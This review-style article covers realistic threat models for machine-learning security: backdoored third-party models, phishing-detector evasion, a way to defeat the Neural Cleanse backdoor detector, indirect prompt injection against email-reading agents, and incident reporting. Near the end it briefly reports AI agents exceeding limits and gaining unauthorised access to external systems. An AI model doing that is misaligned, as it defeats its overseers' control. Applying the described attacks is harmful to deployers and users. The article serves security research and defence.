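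Third-party models may give attackers a more common way in than training data. Almost half of respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained, meaning they trained it further on their own data, and only 24.3% used no third-party models. An attacker who plants a backdoor in such a model beforehand needs no access to the company's data. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers studied fine-tuning, so research has not neglected this route. As with public data, however, using an outside model does not mean that an attacker controls it, and the survey did not ask whether the models came from established or unknown suppliers. The same applies to the open-source code that 88.8% of respondents used. Researchers have shown that a manipulated software library can tamper with training, but the attacker first has to get it onto the company's machines.

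### Security knowledge and access

Grosse and colleagues tested whether seven factors, including knowledge of security and of AI security, company size and team size, were related to how much access outsiders had to systems or to the use of public data and outside models. Neither kind of security knowledge was significantly related to any of these outcomes. The only significant results were that respondents with more AI experience, or with more mature AI projects, used less public data.

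Because the researchers ran 56 tests, they set a strict threshold of *p* < 0.0009 to avoid chance findings. A correlation of −0.23 only just passed it, so the survey could have missed weaker relationships. Respondents also reported their own years of experience. An engineer who knows about security may have no say in whether the company opens its model to the public. The researchers suggest that the business model, the application or the industry may matter more. For example, a company that sells image recognition over the internet has to accept images from strangers, even if its staff know a lot about evasion.

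They also infer from this result that making AI systems more secure will require regulation. The survey provides little support for this, because it measured who could reach a system and not how well the company had protected it. Companies may have good defences on models that anyone can query, and may not need them on models that nobody outside can reach.

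## The argument for realistic threat modelling

### What Biggio has argued

In two papers on poisoning, Biggio and his co-authors criticised researchers for assuming that attackers have too much control or knowledge. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, by Cinà, Biggio and eight others, called some earlier threat models "not well representative of what may happen" in many real situations. Some researchers had let the attacker control almost the entire training set, which makes successful poisoning unsurprising. Others had designed an attack to make a model misclassify a few particular images, then measured its success on those same images. In practice, an attacker cannot know exactly how a camera will capture an object in changing light, so the attack may fail on a slightly different picture.

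Cinà and colleagues asked researchers to limit what the attacker knows and how much of the training data the attacker controls. They also asked for attacks that are harder to detect and that adapt to the defences of a real application. These two additions make the attacker more capable, so their idea of realism involves more than weakening the attacker.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, including Biggio, followed in 2024 with a shorter article for general computing readers, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*. They put impractical threat models first among the field's open problems and asked for work that would "better reflect realistic application constraints". They recommended ordinary precautions alongside specialised defences: restricting who can change training data, monitoring the system, and recording who altered what. Biggio and his co-authors did not suggest in either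 paper that companies could ignore poisoning.

Other researchers have made a broader case that also covers evasion and the economics of crime. They argue that attackers take the cheapest route, that a model is only one part of a larger system, and that outsiders usually have limited access to it. They conclude that researchers should study attacks that are possible and worthwhile under those conditions, and that companies should address those attacks first. Biggio is not an author of the two papers that make this argument most fully, the 2023 survey of 271 practitioners and Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues' *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022).

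### Do attackers take the cheapest route?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has six authors, four of whom worked at Meta, Norton or Robust Intelligence, and it draws on company data that academics seldom see. One case study concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a well-known website to collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites, and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers had to go through 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest looked unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

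The 100 suspicious pages relied on simple tricks, often several at once. The phishers restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades, and Apruzzese and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had computed gradients to make any of these pages.

The study is good evidence that low-effort tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses more demanding ones. Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at pages the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed any phishing page that an attacker had made it confidently accept. They also concede that they would have to ask the attacker to be certain how a page was made.

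They also examined what "cheap" means, using a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page.

| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two specialists, finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | – |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

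The winners' attack used the fewest queries, the measure by which most research judges attacks. They had planned to copy the detectors by querying them heavily, but when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred queries, they relied on expert manipulation of the pages' code instead. The number of days they took overstates their effort, since they spent some of that time watching their rivals. Still, a low query count alone does not make an attack attractive, because a criminal facing no query limit would probably prefer the fourth team's method.

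*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), which Biggio co-wrote, supports the same conclusion. It covers 32 incidents, some from earlier reports and some newly gathered. The researchers collected new cases because published reports usually left out the details about the company and the application that would explain an attacker's motives. Many of the incidents happened because organisations had not followed established security and privacy practice. The researchers thought access control might help somewhat against direct attacks on AI, but they found little scientific work on best practice.

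But known incidents are a biased sample. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, and a subtle attack on a model is harder to notice than a stolen password, particularly when, as Mink and colleagues found, nobody monitors for it. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, in August 2022, "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. MIT, which runs an online viewer for the database, notes that the database relies on submissions, so the low counts may reflect what people notice and submit as much as what attackers do.

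One argument that attackers take the cheapest route does not depend on incident reports. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, said that the expensive part was building a tool that produced varied attacks without a recognisable signature, not computing an adversarial example, and that plenty of existing attacks already got past detection. This gives criminals a good reason to choose something simpler, but only while building such a tool remains expensive.

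### The model as one part of a system

Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers. The first looks for bots and scripts, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users. Only the fourth judges the content itself, with the kind of image or text classifier that researchers usually attack. A spammer has to get past all four layers. If she fails, she does not learn which one stopped her, and Facebook may respond differently to the same post another time. The first layer also obstructs any attack that sends many queries in a short time. The description comes from Facebook itself, and is better evidence of the system's design than of how much spam gets through.

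A weak model may therefore sit inside a well-protected system, but a system can also have weaknesses outside its model. In work that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss, Xiao and colleagues altered images so that the software preparing them for the model turned them into different pictures. The attack worked even though the model labelled these pictures correctly. Nassi and colleagues made real cars stop for flat projected figures, because the manufacturers had tuned the cars to prioritise anything shaped like a person. Testing the model alone would have missed both problems.

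If other parts of the system can stop an attack, a company may not need a robust model, meaning one that attackers cannot easily fool. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that this is true of most companies. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy *A* with a robust one that is less accurate by *z*, when a share *p* of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The error rates are then

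ordinary model: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* = 1 − *A* + *pA*

robust model: 1 − *A* + *z*

If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worth having only when *z*, the accuracy it gives up, is less than *pA*. If the standard model is 95% accurate (*A*) and 1% of inputs are attacks (*p*), the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points, so its accuracy must stay above 94.05%. This calculation leaves out training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing for the robust model.

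The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same calculation allows a loss of 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can cost far more than that, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not help recover it. A company also needs an estimate of *p*, but the known incidents are too few and too unrepresentative to provide one. The model is a better argument for deciding case by case than for the general advice against robustness.

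### Limited access and the defence of worst-case tests

Most companies in Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey kept their training data and model parameters from outsiders. Researchers can still have reason to test against attackers who have both. Cinà and colleagues defend such worst-case tests in the passage of *Wild Patterns Reloaded* where they also criticise unrealistic assumptions.

Like the PDF detectors, a defence against backdoors called Neural Cleanse can look safer than it is when tested against a weak attacker. It searches for the change that would make a model mistake one class for another. In a clean model, this change is usually scattered across the whole image, while in a backdoored model it may be a small patch, such as a yellow sticker. But an attacker who knows this can add correctly labelled images containing the sticker to the training data, which makes the pattern harder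 to reconstruct. In their 2024 article, Cinà and colleagues therefore treat an attacker's ignorance of a defence as extra protection that nobody should rely on.

An attacker's limited knowledge may also protect a system less than its owner expects. Apruzzese and colleagues cite work by Song and Mittal, who found that the gap in accuracy between white-box and black-box attacks was much smaller than previously estimated. Attackers may also gain more access later, if a company publishes a model it once kept private or connects an internal tool to its website. A defence tested only against weak outsiders would then offer an unknown degree of protection.

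Apruzzese and colleagues accept much of this. They think it is appropriate for researchers to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, and reasonable for companies with limited budgets to deal with common threats first. They also warn against the opposite mistake of imagining an attacker who has almost no access but uses a very sophisticated method when a simpler one would achieve the same goal.

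They object to the balance of research. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used image data, but only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems. More than a quarter never mentioned cost. They therefore want researchers to estimate what an attack costs and what the attacker gains, and to recommend a defence only if it costs less than the damage it is likely to prevent. Researchers can use worst-case tests to estimate the damage, but not how likely it is.

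### Agents that read untrusted text

The claim that outsiders have limited access is weakest for AI agents. These systems use large language models to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as email, a browser or a company's files. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker does not need an account or to see the model's outputs.

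For example, anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to a company assistant that reads incoming mail, even if only employees can use the assistant. A respondent to the survey of 271 practitioners could still have described the assistant's inputs as closed to third parties, so the survey's access figures cannot be applied to such agents.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues wrote that the wider range of attacks on agents "fundamentally alters the threat model" for older AI systems. Two editors prepared the paper with input from 23 experts, including Biggio. The statement is not evidence of Biggio's own view, because contributors did not necessarily endorse every part of the paper.

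The same paper repeats that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software suppliers to attacks optimised against a model. Pustozerova and colleagues cite *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and the 32 incidents for this claim. That evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, so it shows little about how people attack agents now. The paper also lists publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026 in commercial products, including GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio. These show that agents in real use had exploitable flaws, though a catalogue entry alone does not show whether criminals exploited them.

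Even if attackers still prefer low-effort methods, that is no longer a reason for them to avoid attacking the model. An injected instruction can be an ordinary sentence, which takes little expertise and no gradient computation to write. The economic argument that made adversarial examples look unattractive to attackers is therefore a reason for researchers to study prompt injection.

The case for emphasizing whole systems is stronger. Pustozerova and colleagues report that several researchers now want designers to treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted component and to enforce security rules outside it. For example, an assistant that can read mail but cannot send anything out can do less harm if it follows an injected instruction, but it is also less useful. If an agent has broad permissions, a weakness in the model exposes everything the agent can reach. Components that each work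 as intended can also create a vulnerability when they interact, so testing them separately is not enough.

### Counting and reporting incidents

Better incident data could show whether attackers have turned to these methods, but the number of incidents depends on how an incident is defined. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was no agreed definition as of July 2025. The paper's working definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

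*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines AI security incidents more narrowly. An event must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and lead to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of legal rights. Under this definition, a flaw in an agent that a researcher reports before anyone exploits it is a vulnerability, not an incident. A later revision of the paper compares existing collections as of July 2026. Five of these collections appear below.

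| Collection | Entries | What it covers | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident monitor | More than 16,600 | Ethical problems, security, and harmful uses of AI | Research papers and media |
| Huntr | More than 2,300 | Software security | Submissions by users |
| AI Incident Database | More than 1,500 | Ethical problems, security, and harmful uses of AI | Research papers and media |
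| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Ethical problems and security | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE case studies | 31 | Ethical problems, security, and harmful uses of AI | Research papers and media |

None of these totals measures how often attackers target AI. The largest collection includes failures that involved no attacker. In Grosse and colleagues' survey of 139 practitioners, 17.3% reported an incident, but the share falls to about 2% if only deliberate attacks on machine learning count. Commercial forecasts also need scrutiny. Gartner, which sells research and advice to businesses, predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. The known incidents from that period do not support that figure, but they are too incomplete to refute it.

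Some cases involve no outside attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to external systems. They treat these separately from security incidents because they define security as protecting an AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety as protecting outsiders from the system. Whether a count of "AI attacks" includes these cases could depend on that distinction.

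Bieringer, Grosse and others argue, in a paper Biggio did not co-write, that existing methods of reporting software flaws are poorly suited to AI security. The standard catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), works best when a flaw is a specific bug that the supplier can fix before the details become public. But almost every model is vulnerable to some attack, so another report that a model can be fooled adds little. Bieringer and colleagues want reports to record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, and how.

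The number of cases is another difficulty. Each altered input could count as a separate incident, and companies cannot involve engineers, lawyers and press officers every time. Flaws often have no reliable fix either, so keeping one secret for a few months may not help. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which would spread the work and give suppliers time to adapt.

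Causes are also harder to establish than in ordinary software. A fault may come from polluted data, a reused model or manipulated code, and it may be impossible to prove which. The same fault can also matter more in one application than in another. A vision system that confuses red and green is dangerous in a car but much less so at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. A useful report therefore has to describe the system around the model, even though companies want to keep their data and models secret. One proposed solution is to identify the mechanism behind the fault and reproduce it on a public model, which works only if the reporter has found the right cause.

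Bieringer and colleagues want a governance body, similar to the organisations that assign CVE numbers, to review and label incidents. It would probably need expert staff, since ChatGPT was of limited use for labelling incidents automatically in their tests. In late 2025 the European standards organisation ETSI selected their reporting scheme as the basis for a standard. A common format would make reports easier to compare but would not by itself lead companies to submit them.

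The law fills only part of this gap. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents only when they involve certain listed harms, so it doesn't cover a compromised agent that has caused none of them. They point to European aviation, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and does not punish people for reporting. But aviation reporting was designed around accidents, whereas an attacker might target a system just to force its operator to disclose confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the detailed logs that investigators need from the smaller amount of information a company should publish, but leave open where to draw the line.
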